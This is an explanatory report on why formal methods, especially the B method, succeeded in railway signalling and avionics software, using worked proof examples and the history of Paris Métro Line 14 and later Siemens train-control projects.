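# What made formal methods succeed in railway signalling and avionics software

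## What are formal methods, and what would count as success?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what software must do and establishing that it does so. They combine a specification that has an exact mathematical meaning with an analysis that covers every behaviour the specification describes. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who were helping to draft the aviation rules on the subject, describe this combination in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010) as a formal analysis carried out on a formal model. The definition excludes a careful diagram with no analysis behind it, and a bug-finding tool that inspects only some of the ways a program can run.

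Most software is released without formal methods, but engineers in railway signalling and avionics have applied them for decades to products whose failure can kill. Signalling computers keep trains apart and stop them when something goes wrong. The best-known formally developed example runs the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro. Avionics covers the computers aboard an aircraft, including those that turn a pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory Onera, reports that Airbus has been moving formal tools from research into its avionics teams since 2001.

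### Why testing cannot establish the absence of errors

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Strictly, it gives information only about that input. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

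Faster computers have not made it practical to test most programs exhaustively. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing even this small function at a billion inputs per second would take about 585 years. A control program also carries values from one cycle to the next, so its behaviour depends on the whole history of its inputs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

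A tester might reply that nobody needs to try everything, because a well-chosen sample will find the errors that matter. Often it does. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a case where it did not. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range in which the value can lie. The range runs from position *low* to position *high*, and the usual way to find its middle is

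mid = (low + high) / 2

A signed 32-bit integer can't hold a number larger than 2^31 − 1. If *low* and *high* add up to more than that, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program tries to read an element at a negative position. Bloch had written this line for Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Roughly half of all the pairs with 0 ≤ low ≤ high that 32-bit integers can represent trigger the error. But these pairs arise only in lists of around a billion elements or more, and for most of that time nobody had such lists to test with.

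The same error had survived for two decades in a well-known textbook, whose author had both tested the program and proved it correct. His proof assumed that the line computed the average of two numbers, which is true for mathematical integers but doesn't always hold for computer integers. A proof is about a model of the program, so it applies to the machine only as far as the model matches it. The error is easy to find once the model includes 32-bit arithmetic. In *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, Erkok gives the midpoint calculation to an automatic prover, which reports the overflow. Bloch concluded that programmers need proof and testing together, and in practice the railway signalling and avionics industries have kept both.

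Some requirements are also poorly suited to testing, whatever the budget. "The program never enters this error state" applies to every execution, and as Brown and colleagues note, no finite set of test cases can in general verify that something always or never happens.

### Three families of analysis

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to the avionics software standard DO-178C, recognises deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation. The midpoint calculation is small enough to show how each works.

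In deductive proof, an engineer writes a contract for each function. The precondition states what must hold when the function starts, here 0 ≤ low ≤ high, and the postcondition states what must hold when it returns, here low ≤ mid ≤ high. A tool then works backwards through the code to compute what must hold beforehand for the postcondition to be met. This yields proof obligations, formulas that must be proved before the function counts as correct. For the faulty line, one obligation is low + high ≤ 2^31 − 1. It does not follow from the precondition, so the proof fails where the error is. Bloch's repair computes low + (high − low) / 2 instead. The difference lies between 0 and high, and low plus half the difference cannot exceed high, so every obligation can be proved.

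Deductive proof takes human effort. Someone has to write the contracts and, for loops, usually find an invariant, which is a property that holds in every state the program can reach at that point. Tools generate the obligations automatically, but Souyris and colleagues report that proving them usually requires a person to step in. Some proofs are very hard to construct, and some are impossible. But a machine can normally check a finished proof easily, so an assessor need not rely on the skill of whoever found it.

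Model checking requires less of the engineer, who supplies a model of the system, with its possible states and the steps between them, and a property that should hold. The tool explores every behaviour of the model. If the property fails, the tool produces a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in the violation. For the midpoint it might return low = high = 2^30, and an engineer can see at once what has gone wrong. The weakness is state explosion. Each further bit of memory can double the number of states, so ten additional 32-bit variables can multiply it by 2^320. Tools have ways of handling many states at once, which lets them check larger models, but a model that is still too large will keep them from finishing. Engineers then simplify the model and have to justify the simplification. Building the model also used to be laborious. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen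 and Cofer, 2010) describes software that translates designs from commercial modelling languages directly into the input of model checkers, and presents three case studies of its use on industrial systems.

Abstract interpretation requires the least from its user. The tool computes an over-approximation of all the states a program can reach, typically by calculating with ranges of values instead of single values. Suppose *low* and *high* are each known only to lie between 0 and 2^31 − 1. Their sum then lies between 0 and 2^32 − 2, and part of that range is too large for the machine, so the tool correctly warns of an overflow. The repaired line instead adds half the difference to *low*. Half the difference lies between roughly −2^30 and 2^30, so adding *low* gives an upper bound of about 3 × 2^30, and the tool warns again. This second warning is a false alarm. *low* never exceeds *high* at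 that line when the program runs, so the overflow cannot happen, but separate ranges for the two variables do not record how they relate.

That second warning is a false alarm, a report of an error that cannot occur in any real execution. One false alarm is harmless, but thousands are a problem because an engineer has to examine each of them and a real error may be among them. A more refined approximation that tracks low ≤ high would remove this false alarm but require more computation. Souyris and colleagues observe that reducing the number of false alarms usually means specialising the tool to a particular kind of program. Abstract interpretation also suits a narrower range of properties than deductive proof. It works well for general properties such as the absence of run-time errors (operations with no defined result, like division by zero) or a limit on memory use, but engineers rarely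 use it to show that a function computes what its designers wanted.

All three kinds of analysis have to be sound, meaning that they never miss an error of the kind they look for. A sound tool may still raise false alarms or give up without an answer. DO-333, as quoted in the tool maker AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, counts only sound analyses as formal. Computability theory shows that no automatic tool can decide every interesting property of every program, always finish, and always be right. Deductive proof therefore needs human labour, some model-checking runs do not finish, and abstract interpretation can raise false alarms.

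Which drawbacks are tolerable has changed over time. Early aviation guidance, from 1993, concentrated on deductive methods. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, better automation and faster computers have made model checking and abstract interpretation attractive too. The three methods can also complement one another. For NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, engineers at Rockwell Collins applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same two-channel flight guidance system.

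A sound analysis can still be wrong if one of its assumptions is false. For example, if an analysis assumes that a sensor only delivers values within a certain range, its result cannot be relied on for values outside that range. Brown and colleagues therefore say that a developer must justify every assumption to the authority.

### Verification and validation

Two questions recur throughout the history of formal methods: whether a program meets its specification (verification) and whether the specification is the right one (validation). It is easy to answer one and believe that both have been answered. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the current European standard for railway software, defines verification as confirmation that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and ties validation to a specific intended use and users' needs.

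Engineers could prove that a metro train's door-control program meets a specification requiring the doors to open only when the train is stationary. If the specification doesn't also require a platform on the side where the doors open, the program may let passengers step out onto the track even though the proof is correct.

Formal analysis settles completely whether a design meets a stated requirement, but it does not guarantee that every requirement has been stated. Engineers can check systematically for some gaps, for instance by confirming that the specification gives an output for every combination of inputs, but these checks cannot find a hazard that nobody thought of. A person also has to review the translation from ordinary language into logic, because a formula can be precise and still not mean what the original sentence meant.

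This matters because the errors found in fielded systems tend to lie in the requirements and seldom in the code, according to Moy and Ledinot (2013), whose *Testing or Formal Verification* draws on experience at Airbus and the aircraft maker Dassault-Aviation. According to slides from NASA's Langley Research Center, trouble in avionics often comes from physically possible situations that nobody anticipated, such as an odd hardware failure. CENELEC's standard states that nobody knows how to prove safety-related software of reasonable complexity free of faults, especially faults in specification and design.

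Formal methods give some indirect help with validation. Writing a requirement in logic forces its author to settle questions that would otherwise wait until someone wrote the code, and a tool can then check the requirements for contradictions. But a proof of the program only verifies that it meets its specification.

### Integrity levels

Both industries grade software by the harm a failure could do, and the grade, or integrity level, determines how strict development must be. European railways use five levels, Basic Integrity and then safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. At SIL 3 and 4, CENELEC's standard makes testing mandatory and formal proof "highly recommended". Developers may instead replace proof with conventional static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

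Aviation software levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. A safety assessment of the whole system sets the level before software development under DO-178C begins. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level D software has to satisfy 26 objectives and level A software 71.

### Four tests of success

Any verdict on formal methods depends on what we count as a formal method. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, a paper from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, argues that successes go unrecognised because people still associate the term with early prototypes and do not apply it to the tools that grew out of them. It is safer to classify a technique by what it does than by what its users call it, and to ask four questions about it.

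This report judges the success of a formal method by four criteria. The first is whether engineers used it on deployed products, because a supplier with a contract to deliver a train or an aircraft cannot pick a problem that suits its tool, as a research team can. The second is whether the authority that approves the product accepted the results as evidence. If it did not, the firm had to do all the usual testing in addition to the proof. The third is whether few or no coding defects came to light afterwards, in later tests or in service. The fourth is whether the cost was low enough for firms to continue using the method.

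The question about defects concerns coding defects and deliberately leaves out accidents. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, appeared in 1992. DO-178B relied mainly on testing, so an accident-free record is not evidence that proof does better than very careful testing. The number of errors found in code after it has been proved can at least count against the method. Errors in the specification belong to validation and need a separate account.

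Cost is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. Avionics projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, so a technique that replaces some of the testing could save a lot of money. Moy and Ledinot report that formal verification was cost-effective at both Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, mainly because engineers can repeat an automated analysis cheaply each time the software changes. However, their article has co-authors at both firms, and neither firm published full accounts. A firm's decision to use the method again on its next product is better evidence than its own estimate of the savings.

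## How does the B method turn a specification into proved code?

In the B method, proof begins before the code is written, unlike in the binary search example, where the code already existed. Engineers write the specification as a mathematical model, replace it step by step with versions closer to a program, and prove that each version satisfies the one before. A tool then translates the final version into an ordinary programming language.

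The French mathematician Jean-Raymond Abrial devised B in the late 1980s and set it out in *The B-Book* (1996). He had earlier helped to create Z, a notation that *B Method* (Franceschino, 2017) describes as good for writing specifications but not for developing programs from them. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) write in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that B aims to keep errors out by proving software during development, instead of looking for them by testing afterwards. They work for ClearSy, which develops Atelier B, the main software tool for the method.

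### The abstract machine

The engineer starts by writing an abstract machine. It has a state, held in variables, an invariant that the state must always satisfy, and operations that read or change the state. The variables can be mathematical objects such as sets, and the engineer need not yet decide how a computer would store them. Here is a small machine for a train, in slightly simplified notation:

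```
MACHINE Train
VARIABLES speed, doors
INVARIANT
    speed ∈ NAT ∧ doors ∈ {open, closed} ∧
    (doors = open ⇒ speed = 0)
INITIALISATION
    speed, doors := 0, closed
OPERATIONS
    open_doors   = PRE speed = 0 THEN doors := open END
    close_doors  = doors := closed
    set_speed(v) = PRE v ∈ NAT THEN speed := v END
END
```

NAT is the set of natural numbers the computer can represent, and PRE introduces a precondition. The last line of the invariant is the safety requirement that the speed is 0 whenever the doors are open.

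The machine is consistent if its initial state satisfies the invariant and every operation preserves it. The invariant then holds in every state the machine can reach. To express this as formulas, B uses the notation [S]I, where S is the body of an operation and I is the invariant. [S]I is the weakest condition that, if true before S runs, guarantees that I is true afterwards. Any other condition that guarantees this implies [S]I.

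A tool can calculate [S]I from the text of the operation without running it. For an assignment x := E, it replaces every x in I with E. ClearSy's *B Language Reference Manual* gives the example [x := 3](y + x < 0), which is y + 3 < 0. For a conditional that runs S if C is true and T otherwise, the result is (C ⇒ [S]I) ∧ (¬C ⇒ [T]I).

The proof obligation for an operation with precondition P and body S is

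I ∧ P ⇒ [S]I

In words, if the invariant and the precondition hold before the operation, the invariant still holds after it. The initialisation has no earlier state, so it must establish I on its own. It does so here because the doors start closed.

The body of open_doors sets *doors* to *open*, so the tool replaces *doors* with *open* in the safety requirement and gets open = open ⇒ speed = 0. The left-hand side is always true, which leaves speed = 0 to prove. This is the operation's precondition, so the proof is finished.

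The operation set_speed does not go so well. Writing v in place of *speed* gives the obligation

(doors = open ⇒ speed = 0) ∧ v ∈ NAT ⇒ (doors = open ⇒ v = 0)

If the doors are open, it follows that the train is standing still now, but not that v is 0. With v = 30, the operation would drive the train off with its doors open. The goal "doors = open ⇒ v = 0" is therefore unprovable, and it is also the precondition the engineer forgot. Adding it to set_speed makes the proof immediate. In practice, an engineer might prefer the simpler and slightly stricter precondition doors = closed.

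The caller of an operation is responsible for meeting its precondition. When another B component calls set_speed, its developers have to prove that the precondition holds at that point, and if it does not hold, B guarantees nothing about the result. A command from outside the proved software, such as one from a driver's lever, comes with no such proof, so the engineer can build in a test instead: IF doors = closed THEN speed := v END. This version needs no precondition on the doors, because the safety requirement holds for any v if they are closed, and the speed does not change if they are open.

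### Refinement

Refinement replaces an abstract description with a more concrete one and includes a proof that the concrete version respects the abstract one. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes data refinement, which introduces new variables to represent the old ones, from algorithmic refinement, which transforms the operations. Most real refinement steps involve both.

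Suppose a signalling program has to record which sections of track have trains on them. The natural abstract variable is a set, *occupied*, containing the numbers of the occupied sections. When a train enters section s, the abstract operation adds s to the set:

S: occupied := occupied ∪ {s}, with precondition P: s ∈ 1..n

A simple program would use an array of Booleans, *occ*, with one entry for each of the n sections. The concrete operation changes one entry:

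T: occ(s) := TRUE

The engineer must also state how the two representations correspond. This statement is the linking invariant, J:

for every section t from 1 to n, occ(t) = TRUE ⇔ t ∈ occupied

The refinement obligation requires that every result of the concrete operation corresponds, through J, to some result that the abstract operation allows. Thiemann (2013), in *Software Engineering Lecture 04*, gives it in a form equivalent to

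I ∧ J ∧ P ⇒ [T]¬[S]¬J

The double negation is easier to read from the inside out. [S]¬J means that every possible result of S breaks the correspondence, so ¬[S]¬J means that at least one result preserves it. Putting [T] in front requires that such a result exist whatever T does. If the operations return values, those values must also agree.

In the track example S has only one possible result, so the two negations cancel out, leaving J to be proved for the updated array and the enlarged set. For section s, the array entry is now TRUE and s is now in the set. For every other section, J still holds because it held before and neither the array entry nor the section's membership in the set has changed. If the programmer had written occ(s + 1) := TRUE by mistake, the proof for section s would need occ(s) to be TRUE already, and nothing guarantees that. The faulty line could also write beyond the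 end of the array when s = n. Atelier B generates separate obligations to show that expressions are well defined, and *The Atelier B Proof System and Its Improvements* (Lecomte, 2018) lists optional ones for overflow, which was the error in the binary search.

The double negation matters when a specification leaves a choice open. Thiemann's lecture specifies a jukebox that plays any track from a set of selected tracks and removes it from the set. The refinement keeps the tracks in a list and plays the first. If the obligation were [T][S]J, every track the specification allows would have to match the head of the list, and the proof would fail whenever the list held more than one track. With the double negation, the first track only has to be one of those the specification allows. A specification can therefore define what is acceptable and leave the choice of how to do it to later steps.

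A refinement can even discard information, as long as no caller can tell the difference. *Why Would You Trust B?* (Jaeger and Dubois, 2009) gives an example in which the abstract machine stores a set of numbers and returns the largest on request. The refinement stores only the largest number so far. The linking invariant is s = max(S ∪ {0}), where S is the set and s is the stored number.

If C refines B and B refines A, then C also refines A. Engineers can therefore go from specification to program in several small steps and prove each step separately.

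### B0 and the translation to code

The last refinement is called the implementation, and engineers have to write it in B0, a subset of the B language close to an ordinary programming language. B0 allows only data that a computer can store directly, such as integers, Booleans and arrays. It excludes anything that leaves a decision open. The permitted constructs change as the development moves towards code:

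| Construct | Abstract machine | Refinement | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, IF | yes | yes | yes |
| Precondition | yes | yes | no |
| Open choice between results | yes | yes | no |
| Simultaneous statements | yes | yes | no |
| Statements in sequence | no | yes | yes |
| While loop | no | no | yes |

Loops appear only at the end of refinement. Each loop needs an invariant and a variant. The variant is a non-negative whole number that gets smaller on every pass, which proves that the loop terminates.

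Atelier B translates the implementation into a language such as Ada or C. The translation is fairly direct because B0 resembles these languages, but the proof does not cover it. Atelier B's *Applying the B Method* acknowledges that nobody has formally developed or proved the code generator. The tool can also generate code from a model whose obligations are still unproved, and that code has no guarantee.

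When ClearSy built a controller for platform screen doors, the industrial computer it had chosen accepted programs only through the manufacturer's editor. Engineers therefore typed in the translated program by hand, and their colleagues reviewed it against the B0 version. The software went through many revisions, and Lecomte and colleagues concluded that the repeated reviews had mostly cancelled out the benefit of formal modelling and proof.

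For its later safety platform, the company used two routes from B0 to machine code. One is an in-house compiler, and the other translates B0 to C and then uses a standard compiler. Two processors each run both versions on every cycle and check them, and if a check fails, the board switches its outputs off. Either translator can have defects as long as they make the two versions behave differently, but an error that affected both versions in the same way would go unnoticed.

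### Proving the obligations

A signalling engineer at the train manufacturer Alstom created Atelier B's main prover in the early 1990s. The prover derives new facts from the hypotheses and applies rules to break the goal into simpler goals, until each remaining goal is one it accepts as an axiom. One difficulty is that an obligation can come with hundreds or thousands of hypotheses, most of which are irrelevant to the goal.

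Users can set the prover's effort from 0 to 3, though the higher settings may never finish. In Lecomte's example, a small component with 30 proof obligations, the lowest setting proves 24 and a higher one proves 28. For the other two, the engineer guides the interactive prover by searching for relevant hypotheses, splitting the proof into cases or calling a different prover on part of the problem. The tool saves the successful commands as a script and can replay them when the model changes.

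The proof work left to people grows with the size of the software. In the train-protection software that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the automatic prover handled 83% of about 23,000 proof obligations, leaving roughly 3,900 to prove interactively. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) mentions a train controller with 160,000 obligations and reports that proof remains a substantial part of such projects' development cost, even though most of it is automated.

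When the prover gets stuck, users can also give it new rules, which is sometimes necessary because it has only about 2,800. But Atelier B's *Writing Mathematical Rules* warns that a false rule allows the prover to accept false obligations. Franceschino gives an extreme example, a rule that rewrites any formula P as "true", which makes everything provable. A realistic mistake would be harder to spot. For example, the rule (a / b) × b = a is correct for fractions but not for B's integers, where division rounds and (7 / 2) × 2 is 6.

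An added rule therefore needs its own proof. The train-protection project added 3,000 rules. The tools proved 85% of them automatically, and people had to prove the other 450 or so by hand. Atelier B now includes a framework that tries to prove added rules and produces a report for the safety case, the file of evidence that a developer gives to the assessor. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2018) describes a newer approach in which outside provers propose the rules and a certified procedure verifies them before they are accepted.

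The built-in rules and the prover's own code could also be wrong. Jaeger and Dubois point out that a developer could deliberately exploit such a flaw to get a malicious program certified. To check the theory, they encoded the logic of B in Coq, a general-purpose proof assistant. They also built a prover for that logic and proved it correct in Coq. This approach still requires trusting Coq, but many more people have examined Coq.

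### Why a hard proof often points to a bad model

An obligation may be impossible to prove because it is false, as with set_speed, or because the engineer has left a necessary fact out of the invariant. In the second case, the obligation may be true of the real program but can't be derived from the model. In both cases the engineer needs to change the model, and more work on the proof would not help.

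A provable obligation can still be needlessly hard to prove because of how engineers built the model. Suppose a specification has ten cases and its refinement has ten branches. The prover may have to consider all 100 pairings, although only ten can occur. ClearSy's manual suggests adding an assertion that the conditions on the two sides are equivalent, which eliminates the impossible pairings at once. Splitting a large refinement into smaller ones helps for a similar reason.

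Lecomte treats the share of proof obligations that have been proved as an indicator of quality. The editor colours each part of a model by its proof status, and every obligation records which lines it came from, so an engineer can locate problems. The share is only a rule of thumb, because some true statements are hard for a prover designed in the 1990s to prove. A low share is a reason to look at the model again before spending days on interactive proof.

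A suspiciously easy proof can also result from a contradiction in the specification. If an engineer gives an operation the precondition speed = 0 ∧ speed > 0, its obligation is trivially true, because a false hypothesis implies anything. The operation is also useless, since nobody can ever call it. Contradictory assumptions about constants are worse, because they can make every obligation in a component trivial. Engineers can guard against this by proving that at least one set of values satisfies the assumptions.

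### What the method cannot check

No proof obligation in B checks the abstract machine against the requirements document, so Atelier B's guidance leaves this validation to people.

The train machine can pass all its proofs and still fail to do what was intended. If *speed* holds whole kilometres per hour, rounded down, a train moving at 0.9 km/h has speed = 0 and its doors may open. The requirement was that the train be stationary, but the model allows any speed below 1 km/h. An engineer could also replace the body of open_doors with an instruction that does nothing. The invariant would always hold and the machine would pass all its consistency proofs, but the doors would never open.

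Refinement does not protect against mistakes in the specification, since it carries them into the code. It also adds little if the specification merely copies the algorithm, because the proof then compares the algorithm with itself. Lecomte and colleagues therefore keep the specification of a train-protection function abstract. It states how the new values must relate to the old ones and leaves the calculation to the implementation. This makes the proof more informative and human review easier. A signalling engineer can check "doors = open ⇒ speed = 0" against a sentence in the requirements far more easily than they could check several hundred lines of Ada.

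## How was the software of Paris Métro Line 14 built and proved?

The Paris transport operator RATP first used proof on an existing program, the software of SACEM. SACEM supervises train speeds on line A of the RER, the express railway that crosses Paris. RATP wanted to cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two without making the line less safe. Dehbonei and Mejia, engineers at the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom (now Alstom), wrote in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994) that SACEM was the first French signalling system in which software played a major part in the safety functions.

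The safety software was more than 60,000 lines of Modula-2. After its developers had finished validating it, trials on the line revealed unsafe behaviour. Bonvoisin (2016), who headed the safety and reliability division at the operator, RATP, writes in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that this made RATP suspect a weakness in validation by testing. RATP therefore commissioned a proof of the finished code.

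Dolle (2007), in *Le CBTC*, describes three steps. Engineers added preconditions and postconditions to the code and verified them with partly automatic tools. They also rewrote the software's specification in mathematical language, then showed by hand that the annotated code met it. Dehbonei and Mejia explain that the certification authorities had asked for the postconditions themselves to be checked. The engineers derived more complete postconditions from the formal specification. With only the original postconditions, they would have proved the code against an incomplete description of its task.

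The work uncovered errors that testing had missed. Dolle counts about 20, while Dmitrieva's 2014 RATP slides, *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*, report 10 unsafe bugs. RATP had the unsafe scenarios corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989, and Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour in the following 26 years. But proving somebody else's finished code was very expensive, so RATP wanted the proof for its next large project to be done during development.

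### A customer that demanded proof

Line 14 began as the Météor project. RATP's tender demanded formal methods for the safety-critical software, and Matra Transport, now part of Siemens, won the contract in 1992. The line's director, Dunant, recalled in *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14* (2008) that the automation drew on SACEM and on VAL, the driverless system that had run in Lille since 1983. But VAL served small networks and SACEM's trains had drivers, while Météor had to let driverless trains and trains with drivers share the same track on a major metro line.

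B was not yet ready for a job of this size. By 1994, GEC-Alsthom had used it for three programs, the largest about 19,000 lines of Ada. According to Bonvoisin, RATP began paying for the industrial version of Atelier B, the tool its supplier Matra would need, in 1993, and in 1995 it required Matra to use B for the train-protection software. ClearSy, which makes the tool, acknowledges in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that Atelier B would not exist without RATP.

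### A program that runs in fixed cycles

Météor used three kinds of safety computer. One managed the whole line, others each managed a section, and every train equipped for automatic operation carried one. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how these computers prevented collisions.

Railways traditionally divide the track into blocks and allow only one train in each. Electrical circuits in the track detect whether a block is occupied, but these circuits can only be made so short, and long blocks keep trains far apart. Météor's software therefore divided each block into smaller virtual blocks. In every cycle it worked out which virtual blocks a train might occupy, using the track circuits, optical barriers, position messages from the trains and its result from the previous cycle. It then gave each driverless train a target, a point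 on the line that the train must not pass. Trains with drivers received their orders through signals. A driver could override a stop signal, so the software could not assume that every train would stop at one.

The safety program ran as a single sequential task that nothing could interrupt. Every 360 milliseconds, it read the inputs, calculated, and set the outputs.

This sequential design makes proof much easier. When two tasks run at the same time, one may change a value while the other is using it, so a proof has to allow for every order in which their steps can occur. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A sequential program has one order, so it is enough to prove that each cycle preserves the invariant. GEC-Alsthom used the same architecture in all its B projects. Dehbonei and Mejia said they could not confirm how well B would suit parallel systems.

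Fixed cycles also help with timing. B cannot directly express a real-time deadline, as Dolle notes, but engineers can count cycles if the hardware guarantees that cycles start at regular intervals. At 360 milliseconds per cycle, a two-second deadline becomes five cycles.

Matra used B for all the safety-critical software, but not for the rest. Slides by Bonvoisin show that, on board a train, the limit it may not pass is safety-critical but the point where it should stop at a platform is not. An error in the non-critical driving software might leave passengers facing a wall, but the proved software would still keep the train within its limit.

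Matra also kept the program separate from the data that described the line, such as the positions of track circuits and points, so that the program could be generic. The B model stated the properties that the data had to have, and the proof relied on them, so somebody still had to check the real data. RATP built a tool that reconstructed the original description of the track from the data prepared for each computer. Comparing the reconstruction with the original exposed a great many errors.

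### From a requirement to proved code

Dolle gives a small example of the development process. The written requirement is that a train in a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. The abstract model treats the train and the zone as sets of positions on the line:

train ∩ zone ≠ ∅ ⇔ brake = TRUE

The concrete model replaces the sets with numbers. The train extends from a to b and the zone from c to d, and a series of comparisons determines whether to brake. For example, the brake stays off if b ≤ c, which means the train ends at or before the start of the zone.

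Dolle leaves the proof of this branch to the reader as an exercise, but no proof exists. If b = c, the train and the zone have the point c in common, so the specification requires the brake, but the program leaves it off. The comparison should be b < c. A tester would find the mistake only by trying a train that exactly touches the zone, whereas in B the mistake leaves a proof obligation that no one can prove.

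Doing this for a whole metro line took four years of preparation and practice, which Matra engineers Behm, Benoit and colleagues describe in *Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project* (1999). Matra wrote method books, gave new developers two weeks of training, and divided the work among a development team, a validation team, and a team that supported the method and its tools.

Above all, automatic proof had to improve. In 1994 the tools proved 35% of the obligations without help, and by 1997 they proved 80%. Météor eventually produced 27,800 obligations. At the 1994 rate, people would have had to prove about 18,000 of them interactively. Matra also set proof thresholds of 90% and 80% for different stages, and work could not proceed until a model reached the threshold for its stage. This forced engineers to repair a poor model before others had built on it.

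### The coded processor

A proved program can still go wrong if the compiler mistranslates it or if electromagnetic interference, which is strong around railways, alters a number in the computer's memory. The coded processor guards against both. The consortium that built SACEM developed the processor in the 1980s, and Météor combined it with B.

The processor stores numbers with some redundancy. Suppose it multiplies every number by 11 before using it. Then 5 becomes 55 and 3 becomes 33, and their sum is 88, which is 11 × 8. If a fault turns 88 into 89, the processor can detect the error because 89 is not a multiple of 11. This check catches every single-bit fault, because such a fault changes a number by a power of 2, and no power of 2 is a multiple of 11. It misses about one in 11 random wrong values.

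It also misses a correct calculation that uses the wrong variable. If the processor adds 22 to 55 instead of 33, it gets 77, which is still a multiple of 11. Giving every variable a signature, a number added to its coded value, exposes this error. With signatures 1, 2 and 4, the values 55, 33 and 22 become 56, 35 and 26. The correct sum is now 91, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, equal to the sum of signatures 1 and 2. The wrong sum is 82, which leaves a remainder of 5.

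The version that Dolle describes represents each variable X by two integers, its ordinary value X_F and a control value X_C:

X_C = −(2^k · X_F mod A) + B_X + D

Here A is a large number that replaces the 11, and B_X is the signature. D changes in every cycle, so a value that the program failed to update will have the wrong D. If no error has occurred, 2^k · X_F + X_C has the same remainder as B_X + D when divided by A. This remainder does not depend on the ordinary value X_F, so a separate tool can calculate the expected signatures from the source code before the program runs.

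At the end of each cycle, a fail-safe hardware device called the dynamic controller compares the expected signatures with the actual ones. If they differ, it puts all outputs into their restrictive state. A diagram in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) shows that on a train these outputs include the emergency brake. A is of the order of 10^14, so a wrong value has about a 1 in 10^14 chance of passing the check.

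The compiler and the tool that predicts the signatures must be independent, since an error common to both would go unnoticed. Siemens used a commercial compiler and wrote the other tool specially, which makes a shared error unlikely but still possible. The coded processor also cannot detect design errors, because it only checks that the computer executes the program as written.

B and the coded processor therefore cover different steps between the written specification and the moving train. Dolle lists how Siemens checked each step in 2007:

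| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| Written specification to abstract model | Review and functional tests |
| Abstract model to concrete model | Proof |
| Concrete model to Ada | Two independent translators |
| Ada to execution | Coded processor |

For the first step, Siemens's testers worked from the written specification and never from the formal one, because tests based on the formal specification would repeat any mistake in it.

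### The results, and RATP's second opinion

Behm and colleagues report that the finished safety software contained 115,000 lines of B, from which the tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada. After Matra adapted the prover to the project, it proved 92% of the 27,800 obligations automatically. Engineers proved the other 2,254 interactively. Matra dropped unit and integration tests for this software and kept the functional tests. Neither those later tests nor the first period of service revealed a bug in the proved software, and the project stayed within its budget.

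The manufacturer supplied these figures and judged its own work, but Behm and colleagues do report one weakness in the proof. The validation team found that some of the rules engineers had added to the prover were wrong, so the prover could have accepted false proof obligations.

RATP also did its own validation of the software, using different methods from Matra's. Its engineers modelled the safety functions again in another notation, ran more than 5,000 tests on benches that simulated the railway in real time, and then compared the results with their models. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 safety-related criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the last version.

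The 110 anomalies RATP found are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody found a bug after the proof, but the two accounts may be counting different things. RATP worked in parallel with development, so it could have found some anomalies before the proofs were complete. Others could have been mistakes in the specification that the code faithfully reproduced. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break the number down, so it is unclear whether any were in code that Matra had already proved. Their figures do show that RATP's separate validation still found plenty to correct in a formally developed system.

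Claude Hennebert of RATP, the operator, nevertheless said in 1998 that the software had been "almost perfect the first time". During trials, however, Matra's engineers struggled to get trains to run smoothly in some manoeuvres. Dunant recalls that former metro drivers, newly arrived in the control room, solved most of these problems within days.

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that its software had not needed any modification since the opening, even though RATP had extended the line in 2003 and 2007. The separation of program and data may help explain this, because extending the line changes the data but not necessarily the program.

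### Later lines built with B

Matra's successor, Siemens, kept the method and used it on larger systems. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models for the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport came to 183,000 lines and produced 43,610 proof obligations. People had to prove only 3.3% of these, compared with 8.1% on Line 14.

In New York, Siemens applied B to the Canarsie Line, which received a newer kind of system, communications-based train control (CBTC), in 2006. Each train's onboard computer calculates the train's position and reports it continuously by radio. Trackside equipment can then assign each train a limit just behind the train in front, so the protected zone moves with the train instead of depending on fixed blocks. Trains without CBTC equipment also used the line, which complicated the software.

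The Canarsie models had almost 270,000 lines of B and more than 80,000 proof obligations. Engineers had written Météor's refinements by hand, but for Canarsie a tool derived 75% of the concrete model from the abstract one. The safety team had to check less than half of the model against the written specification, because proof linked the rest to the part they had reviewed. According to ter Beek and colleagues, Siemens concluded that the whole process, from specification to certification, had cost less than conventional development.

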